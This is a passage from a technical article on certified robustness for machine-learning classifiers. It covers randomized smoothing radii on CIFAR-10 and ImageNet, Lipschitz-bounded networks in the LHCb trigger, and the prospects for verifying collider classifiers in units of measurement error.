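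For a linear classifier, the guaranteed radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The logistic classifier from the earlier example has a logit of 0.8 and weights of L2 length 2.55. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ changes its logit with a standard deviation of about 1.27, so 73.5% of the noisy copies stay in class 1. The formula then gives a radius of 0.31, the same as the distance to the boundary.

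Training on noisy images did little by itself to stop attacks in the experiments described earlier. Smoothing still needs a network trained this way, because the network must recognise noisy copies of an image, but the guarantee comes from the vote over those copies and applies only to the majority answer. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical L2 length of 28, more than forty times the certified radius of 0.64.

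### How far a radius of 0.64 reaches

If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by $\epsilon$, the L2 length of the change is $\epsilon\sqrt{3072} = 55.4\,\epsilon$. A radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of up to 0.0116, or about 3/255, while the usual test budget is 8/255. To cover that budget with the same noise, the network would have to give the same answer on at least 99.97% of the noisy copies.

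Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen's group classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% probability. If 90,300 copies receive the same label, the bound is about 0.90. If all 100,000 do, the bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of only $3.8\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, that corresponds to slightly less than 9/255, even for a network that never makes a mistake on noisy images.

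More noise raises the ceiling but destroys detail in the image. The group's ImageNet results from 2019 show the effect. For each radius, the table gives the noise level that worked best:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These networks are old and newer ones should do better, but the relation between L2 and L-infinity limits is the same for any network. An ImageNet photograph of this size has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of only a third of one grey level in an 8-bit file. Like any L2 guarantee, it covers larger changes to individual values when they are concentrated in a few pixels than when they are spread over the whole image.

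Cohen's group took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The program declines to answer if the vote is too close, so an attacker can prevent an answer by moving an input to where the vote is nearly even.

### Limits built into the network

A third way to get a guarantee is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda$ if

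$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. If the score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, no change smaller than 0.3 can move the event across the threshold. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a bound for any network, but on ordinary networks this bound tends to be too loose to use. Researchers therefore design layers whose constants can't exceed a set value and train the network under that restriction. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, this is the cheapest certificate currently known, because it takes a single pass through the network.

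Physicists already use such networks at LHCb, a Large Hadron Collider experiment that studies particles containing bottom and charm quarks. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) introduced the design for the experiment's trigger, the system that decides in real time which collisions to keep. The network's output also never falls as chosen inputs rise, so an unusually long lifetime never lowers a particle's score. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that LHCb uses the design on a data stream of about 40 terabits per second.

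A robustness guarantee is especially useful in the trigger because nobody can recover a collision it discards. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) says the bound should limit errors from inaccurate simulation and from changes in the detector during data taking. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) says that without the bound, varying conditions can produce outliers in the network's response, which complicate the systematic uncertainties of later measurements.

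*Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (2026) compares the deployed networks with identical ones whose bounds are too large to have any effect. In simulation, the developers shifted two muon detector stations in opposite directions by up to 20 mm, much further than they expect during data taking, and widened the showers of energy that electrons leave. They then recalculated the networks' inputs, so the altered events stayed consistent, unlike those in most attacks on jet taggers. They concluded that tighter bounds would help against such large distortions but make the networks worse at separating particles under normal conditions, so they did not tighten them. They expect tighter bounds to become more useful when the collider's planned upgrade wears the detector down faster.

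### Would a certificate in units of measurement error suit physics?

A single certified radius suits physics data as badly as a single $\epsilon$. Dividing every input by its measurement error fixes both problems, since both limits are then in units of that error. For the logistic classifier with 10% errors on each input, the L2 radius is 8.6 measurement errors. If the limit applies to each input separately, the classification cannot change as long as no input moves by more than 6.6 measurement errors.

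Nobody seems to have published a certificate of this kind for a collider classifier. LHCb's networks come closest, since they combine a guaranteed bound on the network's response with tests of realistic detector faults. To work out how large a shift an event can tolerate, in units of measurement error, one would still have to combine that bound with each input's error and the event's score.

Verification looks feasible for small classifiers. The network that Flek and colleagues trained to recognise top-quark pairs has 12 inputs and about 7,000 constants, fewer than the aircraft networks in the competition. If each event took 2 seconds to verify, 100,000 events would take about 56 hours on one machine. DeepJet would be much harder to verify because it has more than 600 inputs and several recurrent layers.

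Proofs also have an advantage over attacks when inputs depend on each other. An attack may succeed only by using a physically impossible event, but a proof that covers all combinations of mass and momentum also covers the possible ones. A proof can still fail because of impossible events, but a physicist could exclude them with the competition's new format for writing questions, which can describe non-linear relations. Inputs that are whole numbers, such as the number of tracks, can be held fixed or split into separate cases.

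Such proofs could also set an upper limit on how much measurement errors can change a classifier's efficiency, which an attack can't do. Suppose a classifier keeps 6,000 of 10,000 simulated signal events. A verifier proves that 5,700 of the kept events and 3,800 of the rejected ones can't be reclassified if every input moves by up to one measurement error. The efficiency must then stay between 57% and 62% for any combination of these errors.

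Smoothing suits physics data less well. If the noise added to each of 30 inputs equals that input's measurement error, a 90% vote certifies an L2 radius of 1.28 measurement errors. Shifting all 30 inputs by one measurement error is a change of length 5.5 in the same units, so ordinary measurement errors would usually fall outside the certified radius. Physicists could add more noise, but that would blur the differences between signal and background.

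The allowed changes can form shapes other than a box or a sphere. In one competition task, a second network turns a few numbers into a sheared image of a digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on every image that the numbers can produce. The winning verifier settled all 72 cases. Similarly, a physicist could place a calibration formula in front of a tagger and let the energy scale vary by up to 2% in either direction. The verifier would then vary one quantity instead of hundreds, and the shifts would be the correlated ones that physicists already study.

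However, a certificate covers only the errors specified in advance. A network certified against errors in every track's momentum and angle could still fail on gluon jets that contain more particles than the simulation predicted. A certificate also guarantees only that an answer stays the same, and a wrong answer can have a large certified radius.
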